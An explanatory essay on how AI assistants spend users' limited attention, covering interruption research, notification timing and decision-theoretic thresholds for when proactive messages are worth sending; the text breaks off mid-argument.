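# How an AI assistant should spend its user's limited attention

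## Why a user's attention counts as a cost

An AI assistant, such as ChatGPT or Claude, is a computer program that answers questions and does tasks for a person who instructs it in ordinary language. Reading what it writes takes time and thought that the person can't then use for anything else. Because the user's attention is limited, an assistant has to judge how long its answers should be, when to stop to ask a question or seek permission, and when to speak up without being asked.

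### Simon on scarce attention

The usual starting point is Herbert Simon's 1971 essay "Designing Organizations for an Information-Rich World," which began as a talk. Simon won the 1978 Nobel prize in economics for his research on how organizations make decisions. *Information and Attention*, which applies the talk to 2025, points out that Simon's information-rich world was one of broadcast television and photocopiers.

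Plenty of one thing means a shortage of whatever it uses up, and information uses up the attention of the people who receive it. *Herbert Simon — Information consumes attention* (2015) reproduces the central passage of this argument. In Simon's words, "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention", and people then have to divide their attention among more sources than they can follow.

This moves the problem from supply to demand, a shift that *Designing organizations for an information rich world* (2018) identifies as Simon's main contribution. When attention is scarce, even good information adds to the problem, so removing what is false or irrelevant isn't enough. Three reports can each be accurate, well written and worth an hour, but a reader with one free hour will still miss two of them.

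Simon concluded from this that a new computer or department lightens the load on everyone else only if it takes in more information than it gives out. *Information and Attention* heads its account of the talk "Listen and Think More, Talk Less." An assistant that goes through forty emails and returns three lines easily passes this test. One that returns two pages of analysis on a single email fails, though the analysis may be excellent and the user may be glad to have it. The test is a little crude because it measures volume but does not measure value, and much of the difficulty in this subject comes from having to weigh the two together.

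Organizations rationed attention long before they had AI. Jonaityte and Warglien's *Attention and Organizations* lists control systems, communication, corporate governance and incentives among the mechanisms that steer what people in a firm attend to. An assistant that summarizes mail or decides which question to ask its user is another such mechanism.

### What a message takes from its reader

The attention cost of a message is the time and mental effort its reader spends reading it, deciding what to do about it, replying, and getting back to other work.

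*When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) describes an agent that is building a daily sales report and stops to ask which time zone defines a business day. (An agent is an AI model that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as search, files or a browser.) Reading the question takes the user a few seconds. Deciding may take much longer if they have to remember what the finance department does or find out. Typing the reply is quick. Then the user has to return to whatever the question interrupted. This last part is the easiest to overlook because it leaves no trace in the conversation. It arises whenever a message interrupts someone, meaning that they suspend a task before finishing it and intend to come back to it.

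Wang and colleagues build a similar split into a mathematical model of several agents that share one person. The model adds up four costs for a batch of tasks:

total cost = Σ (w·C + c·S + κ·Q) + η·H

The sum Σ runs over the tasks. For each task, C is the number of time periods until it is finished, and w is the weight on each period of delay. S is the number of times the agent searches existing records for the missing fact, and c is the weight on each search. Q is the number of questions the agent submits, and κ is the weight on the interruption each one causes. H is the number of answers the person gives across all the tasks, and η is the weight on the time each answer takes. Only κ and η represent attention costs, while w represents delay to the work and c represents computing expense. Separating κ from η is useful because an agent may find the answer itself and withdraw its question before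 the person gets to it, in which case the person is interrupted but doesn't have to reply. In one of their experiments, Wang and colleagues set κ at 0.1 and η at 0.5, compared with 1 for each period of delay. They chose these values to run the model, and the values are not measurements of real people.

An assistant can make five kinds of demand on attention. The most familiar is the long answer, as when someone asks whether a cooked chicken will keep until Thursday and gets six paragraphs on food storage with the answer in the fifth. The assistant may also ask a clarifying question before or during a task, such as how many people are coming when a user wants a restaurant table for Friday. In an approval request, an agent pauses to ask a person to permit a specific action, such as paying for the items it has put in an online shopping basket.

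Notifications are the buzzes and banners that alert a user when something has happened, such as a download finishing or a document becoming ready for review. A proactive message is one that the assistant sends without being asked, such as a note at seven in the morning that the train to the user's ten o'clock meeting is not running. Proactive messages often arrive through notifications, but the two take attention separately, because a buzz distracts even a user who never opens the message.

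These demands draw on the four parts of the cost in very different proportions. A long answer mostly takes reading. A clarifying question can be six words long and take ten minutes to decide. An approval request takes one click to answer, but the user has to look at what the agent is about to do before they can meaningfully approve it. Nearly all the attention a notification takes can go to getting back to work afterward. Word count is therefore some guide to the first of the five demands but very little guide to the rest.

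Three more terms come from the way companies build and test assistants. A reward model is trained on human preferences and scores answers during another model's training. An AI judge is a language model that grades the output of other models. A simulated user is a language model that plays the user in testing or training. All three stand in for people, but none of them is worse off when an answer wastes time. Unless a developer deliberately counts the reader's time in the scoring, an assistant can go through much of its training and testing without anyone spending the attention its answers would demand from a user.

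### One person, several agents

In an ordinary chat, the user sets the pace, making one request and getting one answer at a time. But an agent may work on a long task for minutes or hours, so the user can start other agents on other tasks and step in when one of them needs an answer, a review or a correction.

Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift to Agentic AI*, measured how common this is among users of Codex, OpenAI's agent platform. The number of weekly Codex users grew more than fivefold between January 1 and June 1, 2026. In a small sample of individual users, the share who sent at least one request that would take an experienced person eight hours also rose, from 2.1% in December 2025 to 25.6% in May 2026. An automated classifier estimated the hours.

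Johnston and colleagues measured the largest number of agents each Codex user ran at once during the week before June 11, counting agents in separate threads that overlapped for more than thirty seconds. More than 10% of users peaked at three or more, but 67.4% of users on company accounts and 63.9% of those on personal accounts never ran two at once, and most of the rest peaked at two. Codex users were also a minority of the people who had used either ChatGPT or Codex in the previous 28 days, making up less than 1% of those on personal accounts and 17.3% of those on company accounts.

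Inside OpenAI, by contrast, only 10.7% of staff ran just one agent at a time that week, and 28.6% ran five or more at once at some point. Users at the 99th percentile averaged about 71 hours of agent work a day, equivalent to about three agents running around the clock. Johnston and colleagues, who did the research as employees or paid contractors of OpenAI, caution against generalizing from these figures, because the staff have no usage limits, plenty of training and colleagues who built the tool. Their habits may show where other workplaces are heading, but they are not typical of offices in 2026.

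The fullest account of how such a workplace affects attention is *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026), a study by Anthropic, which makes Claude, of its own workforce. By August 2026, the company's interactive agents worked six hours for every hour its employees worked, and Wilmers and colleagues concluded that human attention had become the bottleneck for what the agents could produce. Agents spent 80% of the elapsed time in Claude sessions waiting for people, according to *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), a news report on the study whose title quotes an employee describing the job. The share of interactive sessions that employees used to manage agents, which Wilmers and colleagues call "meta-work", rose from 10% to 22%.

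The 80% figure describes idle agents, not idle workers. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, notes that the study never discusses whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. If it doesn't, the waiting is harmless, and a company that hurried its staff to eliminate it would use up their limited attention to save agent time, which is plentiful.

The employees' complaints are harder to dismiss. One engineer said that the agents ask for help with a juice box in the same tone as for a bleeding finger. When every request sounds urgent, a person has to open them all to find the ones that are. Some staff responded by building an agent to triage other agents' requests. Hochstein, who writes about software failures, connects the complaint to research on automation in safety-critical work. Researchers in that field argued more than twenty years ago that an automated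 partner needs some idea of what the people around it are doing and intend to do. Without that, it can't judge whether it's a good time to interrupt them.

When several agents share one person, the cost of a question also depends on what else is waiting for that person's attention. In the model of Wang and colleagues, the person answers at most one question per period, so each answer keeps the other agents waiting. They prove that no rule that scores each task separately can always pick the right question to answer first, because the right choice depends on the rest of the queue. They also ran a test in which language-model agents did purchasing tasks, four at a time, and a script stood in for the human manager. When the manager was available only a quarter of the time and searching the records had a high cost, agents that took the queue into account asked 3.0 questions per batch, compared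 with 4.0 for agents that ignored it. Their total costs were 11.2% lower on average, though there were only ten batches and the results varied widely. When the manager was always available and the search cost was just as high, the two methods had the same total cost.

### The reading time in a day's answers

Of the demands on a user's attention, reading is the easiest to quantify. Wilmers and colleagues estimated it for their own company, assuming that people read 250 words a minute. According to Hochstein's account of the results, an employee in marketing and communications would need 12 hours to read everything their agents wrote in a week. The figure is 26 hours in legal and policy work and 43 in finance, which is more than a standard working week. For engineers and researchers it is 424 hours, and a week has only 168. Nobody reads all of it, so these figures measure how much the agents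 write rather than how much attention people give them. But with this much text, a person or a program has to choose what people see.

Suppose a more ordinary user gets 20 answers a day from an assistant, each 600 words long. At the same reading speed, those 12,000 words take 48 minutes to read. If each answer were 150 words, the total would be 3,000 words, or 12 minutes of reading. This would save the user 36 minutes a day, or three hours over a five-day week.

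It is an upper estimate because it assumes that the user reads every word, and people skim. It also treats the 450 words cut from each answer as worthless. Some of them probably were, but if one of the day's cuts removed a warning that would have spared the user an hour's mistake, the shorter answers lost more time than they saved. If a cut leads the user to ask a follow-up question, they spend part of the saved time typing it and reading the reply. Whether a sentence is worth the time it takes to read depends on what the user would have done without it, which a word count can't measure.

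The sum also leaves out what the user loses by switching between tasks, which experimenters have measured in laboratories and offices. Twenty answers a day, however short, can still interrupt other work twenty times. If returning to work took a minute each time (a figure chosen only for illustration), the user would lose 20 minutes a day. Shorter answers would not reduce that loss, but fewer or better-timed messages might.

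## What an interruption costs, and what better timing saves

A message takes up more time than it takes to read mainly when it interrupts something. In 2009, the psychologists Deborah Boehm-Davis and Roger Remington defined an interruption as the suspension of a task that the person means to finish. Experimenters still use this definition, for instance in *The effect of interruption on the decision-making process*. The intention to return matters because someone who drops a task for good never has to find their place in it again.

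Multitasking, a broader idea than interruption, means handling several tasks over the same period, such as cooking while following a radio play, whether or not one task interrupts another. A distraction takes some attention while the task continues. Drilling in the street distracts a person who keeps writing, and so does a phone that buzzes but stays in their pocket. If they take the phone out and start to reply, the buzz has led to an interruption, and they will have to work out where they were in a half-written paragraph.

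### Finding the way back

Researchers measure part of an interruption's effect as resumption lag, the time between the end of the interruption and the first action on the original task. If a user answers an assistant's question and types the next word of their own report nine seconds later, the lag is nine seconds. The minute they spent on the question also took time away from the report, but it isn't part of the lag.

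Many of these researchers explain the lag with a theory called memory for goals (Altmann and Trafton, 2002). It treats a goal as an ordinary memory, which fades and competes with other memories, whereas earlier theories often gave goals a special place in memory where they stayed ready for use. Altmann and Trafton built a computer simulation on this assumption, and it matched how people behave in the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which players must keep recalling earlier goals while moving discs between pegs.

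In the theory, every goal has a level of activation, roughly how easily it comes to mind, and the most active goal directs what the person does. Suppose a user is checking a contract against a price list and has reached clause 14 when an assistant asks which currency to use in a different document. To answer, the user has to make the currency question their most active goal. According to *Interrupting Problem Solving*, the activation of the goal of checking clause 14 then falls as a power function of the time since the user last thought of it, quickly at first and more slowly later.

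Once the user has replied, they have to remember that they were on clause 14. The currency question and clauses 12 and 13 are also fresh in their memory, which makes this harder. A cue such as the cursor still blinking beside clause 14 can remind them, and they may barely notice the interruption. But if they had to open three other windows to find the currency, that cue is gone and they may have to reread a page.

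The theory also suggests that people can prepare by rehearsing their place before they turn away, but this doesn't always help. Adamczyk and Bailey, in *If Not Now, When?*, mention an experiment with a complex task in which people trained to rehearse performed worse.

An interruption of a few seconds can make people lose their place in a task. Altmann, Trafton and Hambrick (2014), in *Momentary Interruptions Can Derail the Train of Thought*, gave 300 students a task with seven steps, one for each letter of the word UNRAVEL. At U, the student decided whether a character on the screen was underlined or italic, and at R, whether a character was red or yellow. The students repeated the sequence over and over, and nothing on the screen showed which step came next. About once every six steps, a box replaced the display, and they had to type a few characters into it before going on.

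Interruptions that required typing four characters took 4.4 seconds on average. On the first step afterward, students did the wrong step 5.8% of the time, compared with 1.8% on later steps. When they had to type two characters, which took 2.8 seconds, the error rate rose from 2.0% to 4.3%. But the students were back to normal by the second step, and when they chose the right step, they carried it out as accurately as ever. After the longer interruptions, they were more likely to repeat the step they had just done than to skip one.

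They also lost very little time. The first step took 3.04 seconds after the longer interruption, compared with the usual 2.73, and no longer than usual after the shorter one. Measured by speed alone, these interruptions would have seemed nearly harmless. Fading memory can't fully explain the errors, since the shorter interruption lasted no longer than an ordinary step of the task. Altmann and colleagues think that what a person is attending to keeps the related steps ready in memory, and that looking away for even a moment removes this support.

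The task made errors unusually likely because the screen didn't show students where they had left off. In most earlier experiments, interrupted people resumed more slowly but made no more errors. Altmann and colleagues suggest that the richer displays in those experiments let people take the time to work out where they had been. Someone writing an email can see where to continue, but someone adding up expenses in their head or following a procedure from memory can't, so a six-word question from an assistant could make them repeat a step without noticing.

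### Faster work under more stress

*The Cost of Interrupted Work* (Mark, Gudith and Klocke, 2008) studied interruptions in a setting more like an office. Its 48 participants, mostly German university students, each played a human resources manager just back from vacation and answered three batches of 12 emails. They worked through one batch undisturbed. During the other two, a "supervisor" phoned or sent an instant message about every two minutes, with questions about staff in one batch and about unrelated matters in the other, such as how many hot dogs to order for a company party.

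| Batch of emails | Minutes on the emails | Words per email | Stress (scale to 20) | Frustration (scale to 20) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No interruptions | 22.8 | 31.5 | 6.9 | 4.7 |
| Related questions | 20.3 | 29.2 | 9.5 | 6.6 |
| Unrelated questions | 20.6 | 30.2 | 9.1 | 6.5 |

People spent less time on the emails when the supervisor kept interrupting, and they made no more errors and were no less polite. But the minutes in the table leave out the time they spent on the supervisor's questions, so they may not have finished sooner overall. They also wrote a little less, which probably explains some but not all of the time saved. With related questions, emails were about 7% shorter and took about 11% less time.

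Mark and colleagues suggest that people worked faster to make up for the time they expected to lose, and experienced more stress, frustration and effort as a result. The researchers did not measure how quickly people worked straight after each interruption, so the faster total time could still include a resumption lag. The strain appeared after only about 20 minutes of interrupted work, and the experiment can't show whether people would get used to the interruptions or wear out over a whole day.

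*Single And Multiple Interruptions Increase Task Performance Time* (2010) reports the opposite on both counts, with longer task times and no effect on stress. The Association for Psychological Science's *Even Small Distractions Derail Productivity* describes research at George Mason University in which interruptions lowered the quality of people's work. The most likely explanation is that interruptions can cause delays, mistakes or strain, depending on the task and how much pressure people feel. A company that tested its assistant only by timing users could easily miss the mistakes and strain.

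### Where the 23 minutes come from

The best-known figure in this field, usually given as more than 23 minutes "to fully regain focus" on a task after an interruption, is far larger than any in these experiments. UC Irvine's summary of a *Forbes* article states it this way and credits Gloria Mark, who led the email experiment, but the figure doesn't appear in that experiment.

Mark gave the figure as 23 minutes and 15 seconds in an interview with Gallup, the polling company. She was describing a study in which researchers followed 36 office workers and timed everything they did. The same number appears in *The Nature of Managing Multiple Activities in the Workplace*, a doctoral dissertation by Gonzalez y Gonzalez (2006) that she supervised. He observed 36 people at two companies in Southern California, including financial analysts, software developers and managers. He grouped their actions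 into "working spheres", sets of actions with a common purpose, such as fixing a fault in a client's software.

Workers who broke off from a working sphere and came back to it the same day took an average of 23 minutes and 15 seconds to return, and were active in an average of 1.92 other spheres in between. *No Task Left Behind?* (Mark, Gonzalez and Harris, 2005), an earlier report from the same research covering 24 workers, gave averages of 25 minutes and 26 seconds and 2.26 other spheres.

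The measured time therefore ran from the start of the interruption until the person went back to the original work, and it included anything they chose to do in between. If a developer answered a colleague's question for 3 minutes, dealt with email for 15 and then picked up the original work at once, the recorded time would be 18 minutes, even though the resumption lag was close to zero. The study didn't measure how well the workers were concentrating.

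The time people took to return also varied widely, with a standard deviation of nearly 54 minutes, more than twice the average. Since no return can take less than zero minutes, some very long gaps must have pulled the average up, and the typical gap was probably a good deal shorter. The average excludes the 18% of interrupted stretches of work that people didn't resume that day.

A simpler reason to doubt the popular version is how often people switch tasks. The workers whom Gonzalez y Gonzalez observed spent about 12 minutes in a working sphere before switching to another. If they had needed 23 minutes to recover their focus after each switch, they would hardly ever have been focused. At that rate, the user of an assistant that sent 20 messages a day would need 7 hours and 40 minutes for recovery alone.

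The figure is still useful as a measure of delay. A question that takes a minute to answer can delay the original work much longer, because people who leave a task often do something else before returning to it. Some of that delay is their own choice, and some of what they do in between may be worthwhile, so it would be wrong to attribute all of it to the message.

### Choosing the moment

A message can be more or less disruptive depending on when it arrives. To find good and bad moments to interrupt, Adamczyk and Bailey had 25 people watch recordings of computer tasks and mark where one action ended and the next began. They expected interruptions to be least disruptive at boundaries that most viewers had marked, and most disruptive in the middle of an action.

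Sixteen students then corrected documents, summarized short videos and searched the web for publications. In most trials, a full-screen news item interrupted them, and they had to choose a headline for it before continuing. Some interruptions came at moments that Adamczyk and Bailey had predicted would be good, such as when the student had just finished a correction or had written a summary but not yet saved it. Others came at moments they had predicted would be bad, when the student was typing a correction or watching the video. The rest came at random times.

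Students reported 56% more annoyance and 49% more frustration when interrupted at bad moments than at good ones. They also rated the program 43% more respectful of their work when it chose good moments. Annoyance at good moments was not significantly higher than with no interruption at all, and good moments differed significantly from random ones only in how much time pressure the students felt. With only 16 participants, though, the study could easily have missed real differences in either comparison. The results most clearly support avoiding the worst moments.

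Better timing did not change how long the tasks took or the resumption lag, but the software logged events only to the nearest second, so it would have missed small differences. Bailey and Konstan (2006) did find a difference when they compared interruptions during tasks with interruptions between them. People interrupted during a task took 3% to 27% longer to complete it and were 31% to 106% more annoyed. How early in a task an interruption comes can also matter. In Cutrell, Czerwinski and Horvitz's study of instant messages, people were more likely to forget what they were searching for if the message came early in the search.

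These results show how much good timing helps if someone can manage it. In Adamczyk and Bailey's experiment a person did the timing, watching each student's screen and sending the news item by hand. Mark and colleagues found that office workers who sat near their teammates did much the same for each other, listening for natural breaks, such as the end of a phone call, before interrupting. This consideration gave them longer stretches on a piece of work, about 12 minutes before switching compared with 10 for people who sat apart from their teams. But a larger share of their work was interrupted, 63% compared with 49%.

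### Four ways to deliver a message

McFarlane (1998) studied the problem because he expected people to delegate more and more work to software agents, which would then have to interrupt them whenever they needed to start an exchange. He distinguished four methods of delivery:

- **Immediate:** the message takes over at once, like a pop-up that the user has to answer before doing anything else.
- **Negotiated:** the system signals that it has something, and the user decides when to deal with it.
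- **Mediated:** another program stands between the two and judges when the user can be disturbed.
- **Scheduled:** messages arrive at fixed times that the user knows in advance.

In his experiment, people played a video game while a second task kept interrupting them. They performed very well when they could negotiate the interruptions, but they sometimes left the second task waiting. When interruptions were delivered immediately, they dealt with the second task promptly but made more mistakes overall. Negotiation is therefore a sensible default when an assistant's message can wait, but a poor choice when the assistant has just noticed a payment going to the wrong account. Even when a message can wait, negotiation takes some attention, because the user has to notice the signal and decide whether to respond.

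In *Silence Your Phones* (2016), Kushlev, Proulx and Dunn asked 221 people to spend one week with alerts on and their phones within reach, and another week with alerts off and their phones out of the way. People reported more inattention and restlessness in the week with alerts. Because the alerts and the phone's location changed together, the study doesn't show how much of the difference came from the alerts. The participants also knew which week was meant to be quiet, which may have influenced their answers.

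Fitz, Kushlev and colleagues tested scheduled delivery in *Batching Smartphone Notifications Can Improve Well-Being* (2019). They randomly assigned 237 people to receive notifications as usual, in batches or not at all. Those who got them in three batches a day felt more attentive, more productive, more in control of their phones and in a better mood than those who got them as usual.

People who received no notifications gained few of these benefits, and they reported more anxiety and more fear of missing out. This suggests that an assistant can be too quiet. If people can't tell whether something important has happened, they may keep thinking about it, which also takes attention. A schedule gives them a reason to stop, since they know when the next batch is coming.

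Three batches a day won't suit every assistant. The study dealt with ordinary phone notifications, most of which can wait a few hours with little loss, but an agent that asks its user a question may be unable to continue until it gets an answer. Such an agent needs a way to separate urgent messages from those that can wait.

### Waiting for a break, with a deadline

One such method holds a message until the user reaches a natural break, and sends it anyway if no break comes before a deadline. Eric Horvitz and colleagues at Microsoft called this bounded deferral. Adamczyk and Bailey proposed a version in which each notification has its own time limit. The system would look for a good moment within that limit, then use the least intrusive signal that would still get the user's attention.

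The deadline keeps the assistant from waiting too long. Without one, a user who worked for four hours without a pause would learn only afterward about something that expired in the second hour. The assistant should set the deadline early enough for the user to act before the message loses its value. If a hotel will hold a room until 2:30 and the user needs ten minutes to decide, the deadline is 2:20.

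Suppose a user asks an agent to compare three suppliers, then goes into a meeting from two o'clock to three. The agent finishes at 2:10. If the user doesn't need the comparison until the next morning, waiting does them no harm, even though the agent sits idle, so it should hold its message until the meeting ends. It might also set a deadline of five o'clock for sending it, in case the user goes straight into other work.

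The decision changes if one supplier's offer expires at 2:30. The agent should look for a break before 2:20 and, if there isn't one, send a silent one-line message at 2:20 with the price and the deadline. The full comparison can wait until three. If the agent discovers that the prices the user is about to present in the meeting are out of date, it should send the correction at once, because it would be useless by three.

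It is hard to find a break in the user's work. A calendar shows when a meeting is due to end, but the meeting may run over, or the user may spend the next hour writing something difficult. But when the user opens the conversation or sends a new request, they have already turned their attention to the assistant, so it can mention a finished job then with little extra disruption. If several agents have finished in the meantime, one message can cover them all.

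Memory for goals also implies that the message should include a cue to the task. The user handed over the supplier comparison before the meeting and has since been thinking about something else, so the comparison is now one of their suspended tasks. "Done, see attached" makes them recall what they asked for and why. "The comparison of the three packaging suppliers is ready, and the cheapest can't deliver before March" gives them the cue and the main result. It takes longer to read but probably saves time overall.

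### Welcome interruptions, and the ones people make themselves

Many interruptions help, so the best assistant is not necessarily the one that interrupts least. The office workers whom Mark and colleagues followed objected mostly to interruptions that pulled them into different work. One manager called interruptions about his current task "interactions" because they helped him think. Gonzalez y Gonzalez cites an earlier workplace study by O'Conaill and Frohlich in which the person interrupted benefited about 64% of the time. He considered interruptions necessary for the work to get done at all.

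Some interruptions improve performance even when they bring no useful information. Altmann and colleagues note that an interruption can reduce errors if it makes people more alert or breaks up a monotonous task. In *The effect of interruption on the decision-making process*, people who were interrupted while making choices did not make worse choices overall.

The email experiment limits this argument. The supervisor's questions about staff were on the same subject as the emails, and they caused about as much stress as the questions about hot dogs. But they didn't help anyone answer an email, so the experiment could not show what a useful interruption is worth. It does suggest that being on topic is not enough to justify an interruption. A question about the report a user is writing still interrupts the writing, so it has to help the user enough to make up for that.

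Another objection is that assistants can't do much about the problem, because people interrupt themselves so often. Mark told Gallup that 44% of the interruptions in the 36-person study were self-inflicted, and the share was 52% in the earlier report on 24 workers. She described closing her office door to write a paper in three free hours, then spending all three on small tasks that had piled up, even though nobody else interrupted her.

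So even an assistant with perfect timing would leave perhaps half of the fragmentation in place, because users also interrupt themselves. This limits what better notifications can achieve, but the other half is still large, and an assistant can avoid adding to it. An assistant can also affect how often users interrupt themselves. A user who doesn't know when an agent will finish may keep breaking off to check, and these checks will be recorded as self-interruptions even though the agent's silence prompted them. An agent can remove much of the reason for checking if it gives a time at the start, such as "I'll report by four, or sooner if I get stuck", and keeps to it.

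## When a message is worth sending

Good timing makes a message less disruptive, but an assistant still has to decide whether to send it at all. The usual answer comes from decision theory, the study of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain. In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), Horvitz proposed that a program should act on its own initiative only if acting is expected to leave the user better off than doing nothing.

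### Four outcomes and a threshold

The program can act or stay silent, and the user may or may not want the help. That makes four outcomes, and each gets a utility, a number for how good it is for the user:

| | Help wanted | Help not wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Program acts | a | b |
| Program stays silent | c | d |

The program can't be sure what the user wants, so it works with p, the probability that they want the help. The expected utility of acting is p·a + (1 − p)·b, and that of silence is p·c + (1 − p)·d. Setting the two equal and solving for p gives the threshold p\*, above which acting is better:

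p\* = (d − b) / [(d − b) + (a − c)]

Here d − b is the user's loss from unwanted help, and a − c is their gain from help they want. The threshold is 50% if the loss and gain are equal, and 10% if the gain is nine times the loss.

The threshold depends on the user's situation. It rises when they are deep in another task, because unwanted help is then more disruptive. It falls when they are in a hurry, because going without help they want does more harm. Horvitz adds that a bigger screen can also lower it, because an unneeded window covers less of the user's work.

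Suppose an airline moves a flight to another gate. The news saves a traveller 30 minutes if they don't know it, and reading it costs 2 minutes whether they know or not. These are the minutes lost in each case:

| | Traveller doesn't know | Traveller already knows |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant sends the news | 2 | 2 |
| Assistant stays silent | 30 | 0 |

Any message takes the traveller 2 minutes to read, and a useful one saves 30. A message is therefore worth sending if the chance that it is useful is greater than 2/30, or about 7%. The assistant should send the news even if it is 90% sure that the traveller has seen the departure board, since a 10% chance of saving 30 minutes is worth 3 minutes, more than the 2 minutes spent reading.

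If the traveller is in a meeting and the message would waste 10 minutes because they lose track of the discussion and have to apologise, the threshold rises to 10/30, or 33%. With a 20% chance that the traveller doesn't know, the expected saving is 6 minutes, which justifies messaging someone in the lounge but not someone in the meeting.

### LookOut: act, ask or keep quiet

Horvitz's team built the rule into LookOut, an add-on to Outlook, Microsoft's email and calendar program. When a user opened an email, LookOut estimated the probability that they would want to check their calendar or schedule a meeting. The estimate came from a text classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, trained on about 500 emails that called for the calendar and 500 that didn't.

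LookOut could also ask whether the user wanted the calendar, rather than opening it or staying silent. A question usually bothers users who don't want the calendar less than an appointment window opening over their work, but it delays users who do. Asking is therefore best when the probability that the user wants the calendar is moderate, so LookOut needed two thresholds, one between staying silent and asking and another between asking and opening the calendar.

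Suppose that opening a filled-in appointment saves 60 seconds when the user wants it and wastes 30 when they don't, while asking first saves 45 or wastes 5. LookOut should then do nothing if the probability that the user wants the appointment is below 10%, ask if it is between 10% and 62.5%, and open the appointment if it is higher. A fuller account of asking also includes the value of information, which is how much the answer is expected to improve the decision.

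Much of the design went into limiting the trouble that wrong guesses caused. If an email gave no exact day, LookOut opened the calendar at the most likely week or month. In one mode it spoke through an animated character, a little like Microsoft's Office Assistant, and if the user ignored its question, the character made an apologetic gesture and vanished. LookOut also waited longer before offering help with a long email, because the team had found that people wanted time to read first. Users could set the two thresholds themselves. Horvitz reports no trial of whether LookOut saved anyone time, so we know that a program can apply the rule but not how much people gain from it.

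### Putting a price on an interruption

LookOut took its utilities from default settings or from the user. In *Learning and Reasoning about Interruption* (2003), Horvitz and Apacible tried to use what people were doing at the time to estimate the cost of interrupting them. They expressed that cost in dollars, as the amount a user would pay to avoid a particular interruption.

A program can't be certain how busy someone is, so it averages over the possibilities. Suppose a user would pay $3 to avoid a phone call when the cost of interruption is high, $1 when it is medium and 10 cents when it is low. If the program puts the chances of these states at 60%, 30% and 10%, the expected cost of a call is $2.11. The user would pay less to avoid a silent pop-up, so its expected cost would be lower.

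Two people each recorded five hours of work in their offices. Software logged which programs they used, their typing and mouse movements, and their calendars. A camera and a microphone picked up whether they were looking at the screen and whether anyone was talking. Each person then watched the video and marked when interrupting them would have had a low, medium or high cost. Horvitz and Apacible cut the recordings into two-second slices, trained a statistical model on 85% of them, and tested it on the rest:

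| Share of slices with the cost level predicted correctly | Person 1 | Person 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Always guessing the most common level | 53% | 37% |
| Computer activity only | 64% | 60% |
| Computer activity and calendar | 69% | 63% |
| All of these plus camera and microphone | 73% | 64% |
| Model trained on the other person | 32% | 28% |
| Model trained on three people together | 55% | 66% |

The camera and microphone added only 4 points for one person and 1 for the other, which is helpful because few people would want an assistant to film them. But a model trained on one person did worse on the other than always guessing the most common level. Even a model trained on three people, including these two, barely beat that guess for the first person.

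Accuracy would probably be lower in everyday use. The test slices were picked at random from the same sessions as the training slices, and the first person's cost level changed only about once every minute and a half. Most test slices were therefore next to training slices from the same stretch of work, and predicting a new day would be harder. The labels also take effort to collect. In *BusyBody*, Horvitz, Koch and Apacible describe a later system that collected them by occasionally interrupting users to ask how interruptible they were.

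### Minutes, money and stress on one scale

The rule subtracts a message's downsides from its benefits, so both have to be in the same units. But an interruption can cause stress, lead to an error or take away a bit of someone's privacy, and none of these is obviously equivalent to a certain number of minutes. In Mark and colleagues' email experiment, counting only minutes would have made the interruptions look beneficial, despite the stress.

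Pricing interruptions in dollars can account for stress, because people can include it in what they say they would pay to avoid one. But a rich user and a poor one may find a call equally annoying and name very different sums. This matters a lot if an employer's system uses employees' prices to decide which of two people to disturb, though it matters little when an assistant serves one person and uses that person's own prices.

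An assistant can't avoid making the comparison. If it sends some messages and holds others back, it is already trading one kind of loss against another, and Horvitz points out that even a threshold set by hand implies a set of utilities. Writing the numbers down at least lets the user dispute them. They don't need to be exact. Doubling the traveller's estimated reading time from 2 minutes to 4 raises the threshold from 7% to 13%, which changes the decision only if the probability lies between the two.

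*Proactive Service Agents* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) extends Horvitz's rule to today's AI agents, giving weights to interruptions, questions, mistakes and loss of privacy. But it rules out any action that the user hasn't permitted, or that carries too high a chance of severe harm, however much the user might gain. If the assistant could confirm the gate change only by reading a travelling companion's private messages, it would have to leave the change unconfirmed, even if the news would save the user 300 minutes rather than 30.

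### Estimates the assistant has to make

Bad estimates can make the rule worse than having no calculation at all. Fu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, built a system that decides when an agent should offer help unasked. It offers help if the probability that the user will accept is at least

C(false alarm) / [C(false alarm) + p(need) · C(missed help)]

where each C is a cost and p(need) is the probability that the user needs help. This is Horvitz's threshold with an adjustment for need. If the two costs are equal, the agent requires a 50% chance of acceptance when the need is certain, and 67% when the need is only 50% likely.

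Fu and colleagues first tried several thresholds on a language model that they had not trained to estimate these probabilities. They scored the results by F1, which combines precision (the share of offers that were worth making) with recall (the share of occasions for help when the agent offered it). A plain 50% threshold scored 80.7 out of 100. The formula above scored 70.3, and a threshold based on the costs alone scored 46.8 because it made the agent miss more than 60% of the occasions for help. After they trained the model and calibrated its probabilities, so that events it rated 70% likely happened about 70% of the time, the full system scored 86.6.

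An assistant with poor estimates may therefore do better with a simple cutoff. In *Do Proactive Agents Need an LLM to Decide When to Act?*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a small separate model with a fixed cutoff of 0.5 to decide when a language model should speak. For one language model, Qwen3-8B, precision rose from 15% to 57%, while recall fell only from 99% to 97%.

But a fixed cutoff doesn't account for the stakes. If there is a 30% chance that the traveller doesn't know about the gate, a 50% cutoff stops the assistant from sending a message that would save an expected 9 minutes and take 2 minutes to read. Both experiments also used AI models to judge which offers were worthwhile. Fu and colleagues found 89% agreement between their AI judges and people, but they acknowledge that such judgments may not account for the strain of a badly timed interruption.

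The assistant also learns less from wrongly staying silent than from wrongly interrupting. As Tang and colleagues point out, it finds out whether the user rejects an offer, but not whether the user needed help when it offered none. If it learns only from the reactions it gets, it may become good at avoiding annoyance without noticing what it fails to mention. The assistant could correct some of this by showing the user a short list of withheld messages at the end of the day and letting them mark any they had wanted sooner, which would take little of the user's attention.

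### A rare but grave danger

These estimates are least reliable when the possible harm is very large. Suppose a user is about to pay their savings into a new account that has a small chance of being fraudulent. A warning takes 2 minutes to read, and earning the money back would take 500 hours of work, or 30,000 minutes. Under the rule, the assistant should warn them if the chance of fraud is above 1 in 15,000.

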